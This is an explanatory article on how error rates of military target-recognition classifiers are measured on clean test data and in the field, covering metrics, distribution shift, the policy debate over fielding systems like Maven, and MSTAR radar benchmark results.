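# Error rates of military target-identification classifiers on clean test data and in operational use

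## Target classifiers and how their errors are counted

A target classifier is software that detects objects in sensor data and assigns them to classes such as tank, truck or person. Armed forces use it on drone video, satellite photographs, thermal images and radar returns, largely because they collect far more of these than their analysts can review. The field, called automatic target recognition (ATR), is decades older than the deep neural networks that now dominate it. Developers measure a classifier's error rate before the military fields it, normally on images whose correct labels they already know. The error rate can be much higher in operational use, meaning on real missions where the output has consequences.

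### From sensor image to strike order

A target classifier takes as input an image, or data converted into one. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR), for instance, builds an image from radar echoes gathered along the path of an aircraft or satellite, and works at night and in nearly all weather. The classifier outputs a list of objects, each with a box marking its position, a class label, and a confidence score, typically a number between 0 and 1.

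The software turns an image into a list of detected objects in stages. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the steps in Faster R-CNN, a very popular detector. It proposes between a thousand and a million boxes and scores each on how likely it is to contain any object. It drops the boxes that score below a threshold, removes overlapping duplicates, and then classifies and tightens the remaining boxes. Radar systems have long used a similar design, which *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces to Lincoln Laboratory in 1993. A quick pass discards background that obviously holds no target, a finer pass separates targets from natural clutter, and a last stage assigns the target type.

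An object missed at an earlier stage never reaches the classification stage. Palladino, Gajewski and colleagues (2024), in *An Application-Agnostic Automatic Target Recognition System Using Vision Language Models*, describe this problem in a drone system for finding unexploded munitions on runways. The system sometimes failed to detect the BLU-26, a small round bomblet, possibly because the bomblet's colour was close to the runway's. The team counted missed bomblets separately from those given the wrong name.

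*Context Exploitation using Hierarchical Bayesian Models* (2018) divides the process leading to a strike into four steps: obtain sensor readings, classify the object, determine whether the reading is reliable, and decide whether to fire. The classifier does the second step, and the paper treats the reliability check as largely the operator's work.

The best-documented current example is the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main software platform for intelligence and targeting. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the think tank CSIS, computer-vision models label potential targets in live satellite or drone video and mark each one with a yellow box on the user's screen. Human analysts remain responsible for validating the labels. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user then selects a detection, compares the available strike assets by time to strike,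 distance and fuel, and orders the strike from the same screen. Harper (2026) reported in September, in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, that a Pentagon official put the number of personnel using Maven at more than 100,000, a count of all users rather than only those who choose targets.

A demonstration doesn't show everything that happens between a classifier marking a target and a unit firing on it. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, studied the exercises in which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven. The staff find potential targets, identify and locate them, select those they may lawfully strike, rank them, assign them to firing units, and fire. Several people therefore see a false alarm and might remove it, but nobody sees a missed target unless an analyst happens to go back to the raw imagery.

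### One table of outcomes

In a hypothetical test of 200 objects, 100 are targets and 100 are not. The classifier flags 95 of the targets and one of the non-targets.

| | Flagged as target | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Non-targets | 1 | 99 | 100 |
| Total | 96 | 104 | 200 |

Four rates come out of this table:

- Accuracy is the share of all objects that the classifier gets right: (95 + 99) / 200, or 97%.
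- Recall is the share of real targets that it flags: 95 / 100, or 95%. ATR engineers often call this the probability of detection.
- The false-positive rate is the share of non-targets that it wrongly flags: 1 / 100, or 1%. Zhou and colleagues list the same quantity as the false alarm rate.
- Precision is the share of flagged objects that really are targets: 95 / 96, or about 99%.

Recall and the false-positive rate each use a single row of the table. Precision uses a column, which includes both targets and non-targets, so it depends on how many of each the sample contains. The base rate, the share of targets among all objects examined, is 50% here. When targets are rarer, precision drops even if recall and the false-positive rate stay the same.

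The false-positive rate can also be hard to calculate in practice because it requires a count of non-targets. That count is easy with 100 cropped pictures but close to meaningless over open country, where every bush and rock might qualify. Engineers who test detectors on whole scenes therefore often report false-alarm density, the number of wrong detections per unit of ground searched, usually a square kilometre. Palladino and colleagues instead used square metres, over runway segments of about 4,270 square metres each. They call their own densities overestimates because their drone flew back and forth in a lawnmower pattern, so one harmless object could produce two false alarms on two passes.

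### Moving the threshold

The classifier in the table flags an object when its confidence score reaches some threshold, and people choose the threshold. Suppose the developers leave the software alone and move only that number. The results might look like this (again with invented figures):

| Threshold | Targets flagged (of 100) | Non-targets flagged (of 100) | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
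| High | 80 | 0 | 100% | 90% |
| Middle | 95 | 1 | 99% | 97% |
| Low | 99 | 19 | 84% | 90% |

Raising a classifier's confidence threshold reduces false alarms but makes it miss more targets. A receiver operating characteristic curve plots recall against false alarms for every possible threshold, so any single pair of rates is one point on the curve. Palladino and colleagues published their results in this form, with false-alarm density on the horizontal axis and a different confidence threshold for each point.

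Other filters also lower the detection rate along with the number of false alarms. A munition on the runway stayed in the drone camera's view for about ten frames, so the team tried discarding detections that lasted only a few. This reduced false alarms slightly, but it also lowered the best detection rate they could reach, so they left the filter out.

The best point on the curve depends on the harm each error can do. A crew clearing bomblets from a runway will accept many false alarms because a missed bomblet can kill them. When the output leads towards a strike, a false alarm can kill a bystander. Radar engineers have often fixed the false alarm rate first, using "constant false alarm rate" detectors that adjust the threshold to the surrounding clutter to keep that rate steady. Recall then depends on the scene.

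### What "90% accurate" leaves open

The classifier is 90% accurate at both the high and the low threshold in the table above. It misses 20% of the targets and raises no false alarms at the high threshold, but misses only 1% of the targets and flags 19 non-targets at the low one. On a sample of 900 non-targets and 100 targets, a program that flags nothing is also 90% accurate.

The number is even harder to interpret when there are several classes. The runway test by Palladino and colleagues covered 21 layouts with 410 munitions of six types, at a confidence threshold of 0.1. Accuracy was 0.68, and precision, averaged over the types and weighted by the number of munitions in each, was 0.75. For the 155 mm artillery shell, precision was 1.00 and recall was 0.28, so every object labelled as such a shell was one, but only 10 of the 36 shells received the label. The shell has few visible features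 apart from its shape and its olive or brown colour, and the software often mislabelled it as one of two other cylindrical munitions. These errors may matter little to a clearance crew, since a mislabelled shell has still been found, and the team counts it as a success in its detection rate.

The 0.68 figure also excludes false alarms over bare runway, because all 410 objects in that sample were real munitions. Those errors appear only in the false-alarm density.

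Research papers on detectors often report mean average precision instead. Zhou and colleagues define average precision as precision averaged over different levels of recall, usually for one class at a time. Mean average precision is the mean of these values across classes. The result also depends on how closely the software's box must overlap the true one to count as a hit. The same detector can score lower on the same images when the required overlap is 75% rather than 50%.

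A claim of 90% accuracy without a stated metric or sample could describe a very good classifier or a worthless one. It also helps to know the threshold and who measured the accuracy.

### Clean test data

Nearly all published scores come from clean test data, which consists of curated, correctly labelled examples that developers hold back from training and have usually collected in the same way as the training data. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025), a white paper for the advocacy group Encode Justice, describes the common procedure as splitting one dataset at random into training and test sets.

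Testing on held-back images guards against memorisation, because a classifier that had merely stored its training images would do badly on new ones. The split is random, so the test images are a fair sample of the pool, and the test score is a fair estimate of accuracy on further images from that pool. The estimate applies to a mission only if the mission's images come from the same source, with the same sensors, seasons, terrain, vehicles and proportions of targets. Statisticians usually state this assumption as "independent and identically distributed" data. A random split cannot test it, since the training and test images share whatever peculiarities the pool has.

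MSTAR, the standard radar benchmark, shows how similar training and test data can be. It is a collection of radar images of military vehicles that the United States released in the 1990s. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) describes the usual test, which splits the images by viewing angle rather than at random. Developers train on images taken with the radar looking down at 17 degrees and test on images taken at 15 degrees. The T-72 tank with serial number 132 supplies 232 training images and 196 test images. The backgrounds are so similar that a classifier can achieve high recognition rates with the target absent from the picture. The test images have been public for decades, so every developer knows them in advance.

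The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes operational testing as a measure of whether a system can accomplish its mission when used by representative personnel, under conditions as close as possible to those expected in combat. Such testing is harder to arrange than a test on held-back images, and for classifiers part of the difficulty is getting realistic data. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, notes that conflict zones are harsh, changeable and full of opponents, all of which obstructs data collection. It concludes that autonomous systems cannot always be expected to perform in use as they did in testing.

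### Calibration

A confidence score of 0.8 corresponds to an 80% chance of being right only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that its confidence scores match how often it is right. If a calibrated classifier gives 1,000 objects a score of 0.8, it labels about 800 of them correctly.

Calibration is separate from accuracy. A classifier that reports 0.99 confidence in every output and is right 95% of the time is accurate but overconfident. If half the objects in a sample are targets, a classifier that assigns every object a 0.5 probability of being a target is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish targets from other objects.

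Checking calibration requires ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of what each object was, so developers normally check it on the same clean data they use for other tests. The result may not hold elsewhere. *Context Exploitation using Hierarchical Bayesian Models* gives the example of a sensor that reports Russian bombers with 80% confidence, once over Kyiv and once over New York. An operator would be right to believe the Kyiv report more readily, because the identical scores don't account for how likely such aircraft were to be in each place.

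### How mission data come to differ

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a classifier was trained and tested on and the data it receives in use. *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder* (2021) defines its three kinds. Here, x is the image and y is the true class of the object in it.

Covariate shift is a change in the mix of images, P(x), while the chance that an object with a given appearance belongs to a given class, P(y|x), stays the same. Soldiers in the Maven exercises told Probasco's team that one algorithm's performance degraded when the weather changed. A tank photographed in poor weather looks unlike the tanks in the training set. The algorithm still worked, and the developers were on hand to improve it. Probasco gives no figure for the drop in performance.

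The base rate, P(y), can change while the way each class looks, P(x|y), stays the same. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) uses both "label shift" and "prevalence shift" for this. For example, if an armoured brigade withdraws from a valley where farmers keep tractors, the tractors and any remaining tanks look the same as before. Recall and the false-positive rate hold steady, but a larger share of the alarms is false because fewer of the vehicles are tanks.

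The correct label for an image can change even when the image does not, which statisticians call concept shift. Colijn and Podar mention changes in legal definitions and in uniforms. If new rules of engagement take armed police out of the class of lawful targets, a classifier trained under the old rules will keep flagging them with high confidence, even in clear images. A new uniform also gives the classifier unfamiliar images, so part of the problem is a change of inputs. If an existing uniform passes from one side to the other, only its meaning changes. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest kind of shift for any learning system, because the change happens outside the data and no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in what the labels mean.

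Real missions combine these changes. When a classifier moves from a summer training range to a winter front, the backgrounds and the proportion of tanks change at the same time. Colijn and Podar add that the environment keeps changing as a conflict goes on.

### Why a test score and a field rate differ

People often confuse three explanations for the gap between a classifier's test score and its performance in the field. One is that conditions change, so the classifier makes more mistakes per object. Zhou and colleagues report that radar models trained under standard conditions often do worse when the viewing angle, the target's configuration or the sensor setting changes. Better training data can help reduce these errors.

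Targets are also rarer in the field than in the test set. As a result, a classifier with the same recall and false-positive rate as in testing can still give its operators mostly false alarms. Retraining it on data from more weather conditions will not fix this.

Some errors go uncounted because a missed target leaves no entry in a log, or because an object destroyed in a strike may be hard to identify afterwards. Militaries that do keep such records seldom let outsiders read them, and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP, 2026) observes that militaries are not open to sharing performance issues. A test score can therefore go unchallenged for years because there is no field error rate to compare it with.

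## Three views of what a test score is worth

Armed forces usually have to decide whether to use a target classifier before anyone has measured its error rate in the field, so they must judge how far to trust its score on clean test data. One view is that a reasonable score justifies fielding the software early, because field use supplies the data to improve it. Another is that armed forces should wait for operational testing, because only that measures the error rate that matters. Some human rights groups and researchers hold that for certain uses, above all choosing which people to attack, nobody can know the error rate well enough, so no test score can justify the use.

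The people on each side mostly argue about military AI in general. Much of the debate in 2026 is about large language models, which the Pentagon now runs alongside image classifiers in Maven, and arguments about one don't always apply to the other.

### Field early and repair in use

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 to run image-recognition software on drone video. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reviews the journalist Katrina Manson's history of the project. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, wanted the software in real use by the end of that year, and the team got it to special operators in Somalia on time. The operators found it useless and disconnected it. With help from a Maven contractor, they later found that it could sometimes pick out people and vehicles. During one live raid, it detected someone hiding in the bushes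 whom no human screener had seen, but more than half of its detections in that period were wrong.

Advocates of early fielding regard a start like this as normal. A developer can't collect in advance all the images that a classifier will get wrong, because nobody knows which they are until the classifier processes them. Once analysts use it, each correction they make is a labelled example with the real mission's sensors, terrain and weather. Engineers can add these examples to the training data and send back a better version.

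Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, recommend this approach for software that plans ammunition supply and air missions. They want command centres to use the software during real operations, partly so that engineers get feedback from users. They take the 18th Airborne Corps as their model. Its first experiment with Maven Smart System, in August 2020, did not go especially well, but by 2022 the system was central to the corps's targeting, and 20 people were doing work that had taken 2,000 in Iraq in 2003. The staff saving doesn't measure accuracy, but it shows how much a weak first version can improve within two years.

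The case for frequent updates is stronger when the opponent adapts. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, Jack Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, warns that AI goes stale if nobody updates it during a conflict. He says the enemy will find ways to corrupt it, and it will end up worse than having no AI. He expects updates every few hours or days. At that pace, the unit would have replaced the tested version well before a test lasting several months produced results.

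Delay can also cost lives. In 2021 a US drone strike that did not use Maven killed ten civilians in Kabul. According to Kraus, one member of the Maven team later wrote that the ten would have lived if the effort to put AI on drone feeds had not been delayed. He blamed the delays on resistance from Google, which had let its Maven contract lapse after its employees protested. Another key member of the team, who had seen US forces attack their own side in 2011, told Manson that an algorithm "would never have taken that shot" and that "the machine can't be worse than a human".

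People working without AI make terrible mistakes, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention two: NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the US air strike on a hospital in Kunduz in 2015. A classifier could be worth having if it reduced such mistakes overall, even while making some of its own. Nobody can check what an algorithm would have done in Belgrade or Kunduz, but the argument doesn't depend on those two cases.

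As a hypothetical example, suppose a unit identifies 100 objects a month and its analysts, working alone, get 10 wrong. With a classifier, they get 12 wrong in each of the first two months, then 6 a month once engineers have retrained it on the unit's own data. Over a year, early fielding leads to 84 errors (2 × 12 + 10 × 6), compared with 120 if the unit waits. But if they make 25 errors a month for the first six months and 6 a month after that, the total is 186. Early fielding therefore reduces errors only if the classifier starts out not much worse than people and improves quickly. On this view, the test score is the evidence that it will start out well enough.

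The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 (Department of War, 2026) also weighs the danger of falling behind a rival. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to rapid fielding, and wants to measure success through continuous experiments in the field, with feedback from operators "within days not years". Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that he considers such barriers "operational risks", so a slow test can endanger a mission just as a faulty tool can. Hegseth is writing about all kinds of AI, and the unclassified text doesn't set an acceptable error rate for target classifiers.

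Military leaders also stress that people, not the software, decide whether to fire. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led US Central Command during the 2026 war with Iran, said that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". A unit can tolerate many more false alarms from the software if analysts reliably remove them before anyone acts on them.

### Wait for operational testing

People who want testing first accept that classifiers need field data and that delay has drawbacks. But they object that a commander can't tell from a score on clean test data whether the unit's errors will start at 12 a month or at 25. They say somebody has to measure the errors in conditions like those of the mission before soldiers rely on the output.

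In their 2023 study for the US Air Force, the National Academies distinguish operational testing from developmental testing, which checks during acquisition that a system meets its technical specification and contract. A classifier can pass developmental testing and still be brittle, working well within the conditions of its training data but failing abruptly outside them. Its confidence scores can stay high as it fails, so users may get no warning.

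Militaries grade the maturity of new equipment on a scale of "technology readiness levels". Browne and Bailey (2025) argue in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* that these assessments miss factors specific to AI, and they propose a separate framework for judging whether AI components are reliable, safe and suitable for combat. The last two directors of the Pentagon's operational testing office warned that cutting oversight while moving quickly could leave forces with "shiny new tools that fail when it matters most" (War on the Rocks, 2025).

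Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, distinguish two checks that software passes before the Pentagon uses it. Security accreditation tests whether a program endangers the network that hosts it. Capability evaluation establishes whether the system does what its vendor claims, under what conditions, and how it fails. They would speed up the first but write that the second "cannot be relaxed". In their view, a model that has never demonstrated its accuracy against a baseline of human analysts "has no business in a targeting cell". They want independent centres to make that comparison on classified operational data and to measure how closely operators working at wartime speed check the outputs.

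Kane and Chaudhry cite the Patriot air defence system as a warning. In 2003 Patriot batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The batteries ran in a largely automatic mode, and their operators had learned to trust the output. A Defense Science Board task force later found that the operators had no way to question the sensor data when the system's assumptions stopped holding. Kane and Chaudhry point out that the Patriot was a mature system with a narrow task and decades of testing behind it. The language models that the Pentagon now aims to field within 30 days of their release are immature and have a broad range of tasks.

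Kane and Chaudhry also dispute that testing slows adoption. Operators learn not to trust a model if nobody has worked out when it fails, and they then stop using it, much as the special operators in Somalia disconnected Maven's software. A short test may also add fewer errors than early fielding seems to prevent. Suppose the unit that identifies 100 objects a month waits three months for a test, and engineers use the results to fix the classifier before anyone relies on it. The year's total is 84 errors (3 × 10 + 9 × 6), the same as with early fielding, but nobody has acted on the worst version. The total would be lower with a shorter test and higher with a longer one. This calculation assumes that a test can expose the same faults as real use.

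Even advocates of testing have not settled how much is enough. The National Academies advise the Air Force to follow the precautionary principle, which calls for caution, pause and review when the effects of something new are unknown or disputed, but not to be "unduly constrained" by it. They say that how much testing is enough depends as much on the operators as on the developers and testers, and that operators will compare the software with whatever they had before. A classifier with a 20% error rate could be a useful addition if the previous method's error rate was 40%, but dangerous if it was 5%.

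### Rule out some uses

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) bases its argument on the law of war, which requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military and to assess the expected harm to civilians. They can do neither unless they can foresee, with enough confidence, how their equipment will perform in the circumstances of the attack. They also can't limit the equipment's effects, as the law requires, if they can't foresee them. Using it against people or objects without that foresight therefore breaks the law, even if no civilian is harmed. By this reasoning, a low error rate does not excuse a commander who had no sound basis for expecting it.

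Human Rights Watch doubts that tests can provide that basis. Engineers evaluate AI systems mainly through simulations and operational tests, which give only "a partial picture" of how a system performs and fails. When nobody can explain how a system got from an input to an output, it is also hard to predict where else it might fail. Data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing software meant for another. Kane and Chaudhry contrast the Patriot's decades of testing with the haste of 2026, but those decades could equally support Human Rights Watch's doubt about what testing can find.

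Human Rights Watch also rejects the plan to improve the software through use. It welcomes "responsible iteration" but says that militaries can't do this on the battlefield, against real people, instead of establishing beforehand how the system behaves. It also doesn't consider it enough to withdraw a bad system later. A lower total of errors over the year would therefore not excuse the attacks a unit made in the first two months, before it knew how the classifier behaved.

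The problem is worst when software selects people. A tank is usually recognisable, and someone can in principle inspect the wreck. Whether a man in a drone video is a lawful target can depend on which side he belongs to, what he is doing, and whether he is wounded or trying to surrender, and the image may show none of this. Human Rights Watch calls these qualitative judgements that depend on context. Such judgements also make it hard to build a test set, because someone has to supply the correct answers in advance. If intelligence officers label the people in the test images, the score measures how often the classifier agrees with those officers, including when they make the same mistakes as the training data.

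The most discussed example is Lavender, an Israeli system that, according to press reports, scores people in Gaza by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. It uses collected data about people instead of labelling objects in images, so it falls outside the usual meaning of a target classifier, but it raises the same problem of finding correct labels. Toh and Ayoub (2026), in *The Business of Military AI*, a report for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, warn that such a system may rely on poor proxies, such as changing phone numbers often or sharing a chat group with a suspect. They also describe SKYNET, a US program that looked for terrorism suspects in phone metadata from Pakistan. Its data on one journalist's movements was correct, but it misidentified him as a member of al-Qaeda because he regularly travelled to report from regions with known terrorist activity.

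Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, criticise the way people assess military AI, focusing mainly on commercial foundation models (large general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots). Engineers in defence and other safety-critical fields traditionally judge whether a system is fit for use by testing it against a scoped and falsifiable claim. "Finds tanks" is too vague, but a test could disprove the claim that a classifier flags at least 90% of uncamouflaged T-72s in daylight drone video, with fewer than one false alarm per square kilometre. Such a claim is much harder to write for "identifies militants", because people may disagree about who counts as a militant even when they have all the facts.

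A score for one piece of software is also a poor measure of how accurate several will be in series. In AI Now Institute's *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, describes targeting systems as chains of different algorithms, each with its own flaws and each feeding the next. If three components are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only 73% of the time. In AI Now Institute's *U.S. Military Is Using AI to Help Plan Iran Air Attacks*, she rejects speed as a justification, calling it "a cover for indiscriminate targeting" given how inaccurate the models are.

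These critics don't think that having a human make the final decision solves the problem, because people tend to defer to a machine's output, a habit known as automation bias. Human Rights Watch cites a 2024 study by Arthur Holland Michel for the International Committee of the Red Cross on how users over-trust such outputs, particularly when they match users' expectations. The display may also give no sign that an output is unreliable, leaving the reviewer to apply the law to information they can't check.

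The critics differ in what they would forbid. Human Rights Watch wants an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions, whether the targets are tanks or people. The moratorium would last until states had met several conditions, including meaningful human control and a requirement that systems be predictable, reliable and explainable. Toh and Ayoub ask the US Congress to decide which types of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons leave too little room for human judgement, and to prohibit them. So neither claims that an adequate error rate can never be known, or that it can't be known for any kind of target.

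### Where the views overlap

Shanahan wants updates within hours or days, but he doesn't want to abolish testing. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he suggests moving some of it from central facilities to units in wartime, perhaps with specially qualified soldiers who wear a patch like graduates of Top Gun. The Department of Defense (2025) also says, in a test guidebook published eleven months before Hegseth's memorandum, that continuously refining a model requires ongoing evaluation.

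Advocates of testing also make concessions to speed. Kane and Chaudhry say the removal of many of the Pentagon's old barriers to AI was long overdue. *The DoD's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* warns of systems that "look formidable on paper but falter in the fog of war", but it also proposes letting validated evidence from developmental tests count towards operational findings earlier.

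Several critics of military AI want more testing too. Toh and Ayoub ask Congress for prohibitions, but they also recommend that the Pentagon expand its operational and live-fire testing. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) defends the military's established test frameworks and risk thresholds against newer "capabilities evaluations", which it calls "a weak substitute". Those evaluations measure an AI model's broad abilities, whereas the similarly named check that Kane and Chaudhry want to protect compares a system with human analysts at a specific military task.

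*Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, combines parts of all three positions. It accepts that militaries use AI in targeting, but asks them to keep testing and refining the models. If software assesses whether the expected civilian harm is proportionate, the paper says, the senior officers who accept the risk must understand how accurate the software is. It also says that commanders, analysts and technicians must remain answerable for mistakes.

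### The questions on which they part

Six questions divide the three views, and evidence on them could change how much a test score is worth.

1. How much accuracy does a classifier lose in new conditions? If recall drops from 95% to 90%, fielding early and retraining looks reasonable. If it drops to 40%, the unit may make more errors in the first months than it saves later.

2. Can anyone predict the loss? If developers could forecast it from known changes in weather, terrain and sensor, a clean score plus a forecast could do much of the work of an operational test, and would go some way to meeting Human Rights Watch's demand for foresight. If classifiers fail in ways that nobody expected, an operational test covers only the conditions that its designers thought to include.

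3. What does the rarity of targets do to the alarms? The answer matters especially for software that selects people, since civilians usually far outnumber fighters.

4. Can a military count errors during a war? Improvement through use depends on someone noticing the mistakes. If an analyst wrongly confirms a detection, retraining on it teaches the classifier the same mistake, and a target that everyone missed adds nothing to the data. Kane and Chaudhry say that no one, inside or outside the program, can say how many of Maven's identifications in the Iran campaign were correct.

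5. Do human reviewers catch the errors, and is the software really no worse than people? A Google engineer who opposed the company's work on Maven told Manson that its supporters say it will save lives but "don't really specify how". Kraus replies that software can spot civilians whom people miss, but he considers the overall effect on civilian deaths unclear, partly because efficient targeting may lead commanders to order more strikes. An army that halves its error rate from 10% to 5% while going from 100 strikes to 300 makes 15 errors where it used to make 10.

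6. What could a test show? Testers can put real vehicles under camouflage nets and invite a skilled opponent to hide them. It is less clear how they could stage a realistic trial of software that picks out fighters among civilians, or who would decide the correct answers.

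## Radar recognition tests under standard and changed conditions

The best-documented public evidence on how much accuracy a classifier loses in new conditions comes from radar images of vehicles. MSTAR, the standard radar benchmark, lists the vehicle and viewing angle for every image, so a tester can change one condition, hold the rest constant, and measure the effect on accuracy.

### How a radar image forms

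A synthetic aperture radar sends out microwave pulses while an aircraft or satellite carries it past the scene. The delay of each echo gives the distance to the object that reflected it. The radar's motion also shifts the echo's frequency by an amount that depends on how far ahead of or behind the radar the object is. A computer uses this shift to place the object along the flight path. Each pixel of the image records the strength of the echo from one small patch of ground.

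Smooth metal reflects microwaves much as a mirror reflects light, so in a radar image a vehicle's flat side plate is bright when it squarely faces the radar and nearly dark when it doesn't. Plates that meet at right angles reflect the pulse back to the radar and appear as bright points. Other pulses bounce off both the hull and the ground, so the roughness of the soil changes how the vehicle looks. The area behind the vehicle appears as a dark shadow because no pulse reaches it. According to *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026), only a trained and experienced viewer can see the subtle differences between such images.

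When the viewing angle changes by a few degrees, some plates stop facing the radar and others start to, so bright points vanish from one part of the vehicle and appear on another. The length of the vehicle's shadow also changes with the depression angle, which is the radar's viewing angle below the horizontal. On flat ground, a vehicle 2.5 metres high casts a shadow 9.3 metres long at a depression angle of 15 degrees, 8.2 metres at 17 degrees, 4.3 metres at 30 degrees and 2.5 metres at 45 degrees.

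Turrets also turn, doors open, and crews add or remove fuel tanks. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (Camus, Monteux and colleagues, 2026) concludes that nobody can collect enough real images to cover every combination of vehicle, angle, sensor and ground.

### The MSTAR tests

Sandia National Laboratory gathered the MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) images for the US Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The usual test covers ten vehicles: the T-62 and T-72 tanks, the BMP-2, BTR-60, BTR-70 and BRDM-2 armoured vehicles, a 2S1 howitzer, a ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun, a ZIL-131 truck and a D7 bulldozer. An airborne radar imaged each vehicle from nearly every side, at a resolution of about 30 centimetres. The vehicles stood on flat grass, and Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) report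 in *ATRNet-STAR* that most of the public images come from a single location.

The usual split, which engineers call "standard operating conditions", has 3,671 training images taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees and 3,203 test images taken at 15 degrees. The collection has three BMP-2s and three T-72s but only one of each of the other eight vehicle types. For those eight, the test images show the same vehicle as the training images, on similar ground and at almost the same depression angle.

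Tests under "extended operating conditions" deliberately make the test images differ from the training images. Testers may use steeper depression angles, or train on one BMP-2 and test on others with different fittings. They may also add noise, lower the resolution or hide part of the vehicle. They usually hide it by blanking out 10% to 50% of its pixels, but Liu and colleagues say this does not look like real cover from trees and buildings. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf counted more than 33 versions of the extended test, so two papers that both report "extended" accuracy may have measured different things.

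The most common extended test uses steeper angles and only three vehicles, the 2S1, the BRDM-2 and the ZSU-23-4, so guessing would give about 33% accuracy. In their 2020 survey, Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf found that published methods trained at 17 degrees averaged 98.15% accuracy at 30 degrees but only 76.32% at 45 degrees. The best method reached 91.72% at 45 degrees. The 18 methods they list individually average a little less, 96.4% at 30 degrees and 73.2% at 45 degrees, mostly because one of them did very badly at both angles.

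These averages describe the methods of 2020. Newer networks score about 99% under standard conditions, which leaves little room for improvement, and some research now aims for good scores from less data. *Semi-Supervised SAR ATR Framework with Transductive Auxiliary Segmentation* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports scores of 94.18% under standard conditions with 20 labelled images per vehicle, and more than 88% under extended conditions with 10. The network also learned from the remaining training images, which had vehicle outlines but no names.

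Steep angles are still hard for newer networks. In 2025 Liu and colleagues trained ten networks on images taken at 15 degrees, from a larger collection, and tested them on images taken at 45 degrees. The best network was right 45.1% of the time. It chose among 40 vehicle types rather than three, so the figure doesn't mean that networks have got worse since 2020.

### Recognising the grass instead of the vehicle

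In a well-known story that is probably a legend, an army trains a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. The network does very well on held-back photographs but fails on new ones. All the original photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and all those without on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. People tell the story about different armies and with the weather reversed, and they seldom name anyone involved or cite a published experiment.

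A similar fault has been documented with MSTAR, where the clue is the grass around the vehicle rather than the weather. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) used ConvNeXt, a modern image-recognition network already trained on ordinary photographs. He blanked out a large square in the middle of every training and test image, which removed the vehicle and left a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. The network still identified the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, averaged over three training runs, compared with 10% for guessing. It scored 99.1% with whole images and 98.5% with only the vehicle and the ground close to it.

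Either the grass or the vehicle alone contains enough information to identify most of the vehicles, so Shaya's test doesn't show how much a network trained on whole images relies on the grass. Other researchers studied this by altering the images they gave to a network after training it. In an experiment by Belloni and colleagues that Shaya reviews, removing the ground cut accuracy from 98% to 33%, almost as much as removing the vehicle, which cut it to 27%. Part of that drop may have occurred only because a vehicle on a blank background looks unlike anything the network had seen in training. Geng and colleagues replaced the ground in the test images with other ground, which looks more natural than a blank background, and accuracy fell to between 50% and 60%.

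Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured how much each part of the image contributes to the network's answer. They divided each image into the vehicle, its shadow and the surrounding ground, and covered all three with random noise. Uncovering a region changes the network's score for the correct vehicle. The region's contribution, known as its Shapley value, is the average of that change over the six possible orders of uncovering the three regions.

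Across eight networks, the ground supplied between 27% and 50% of the total. The network with the highest test accuracy, 98.19%, drew the most from the ground, 50%, and only 27% from the vehicle. Test accuracy did not reveal this reliance on the ground because the grass around each vehicle was as distinctive in the test images as in the training images.

Li and colleagues traced part of the effect to brightness. The ratio of vehicle brightness to ground brightness differs between vehicle types but stays much the same from the training images to the test images. When the researchers randomly varied the ground's brightness to remove this clue, the networks relied on the ground less. The larger networks still used its texture, which can depend on the height, thickness and moisture of the vegetation.

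Shaya notes that in 2004 and 2005 Schumacher and colleagues found that several recognition methods exploited the shared background, and warned against applying MSTAR scores to real conditions.

### Training on simulated images

An army may have no radar images of an opponent's newest vehicle. It can instead build a 3D model of the vehicle and simulate the radar echoes. The classifier then has to recognise real vehicles after training only on simulated images.

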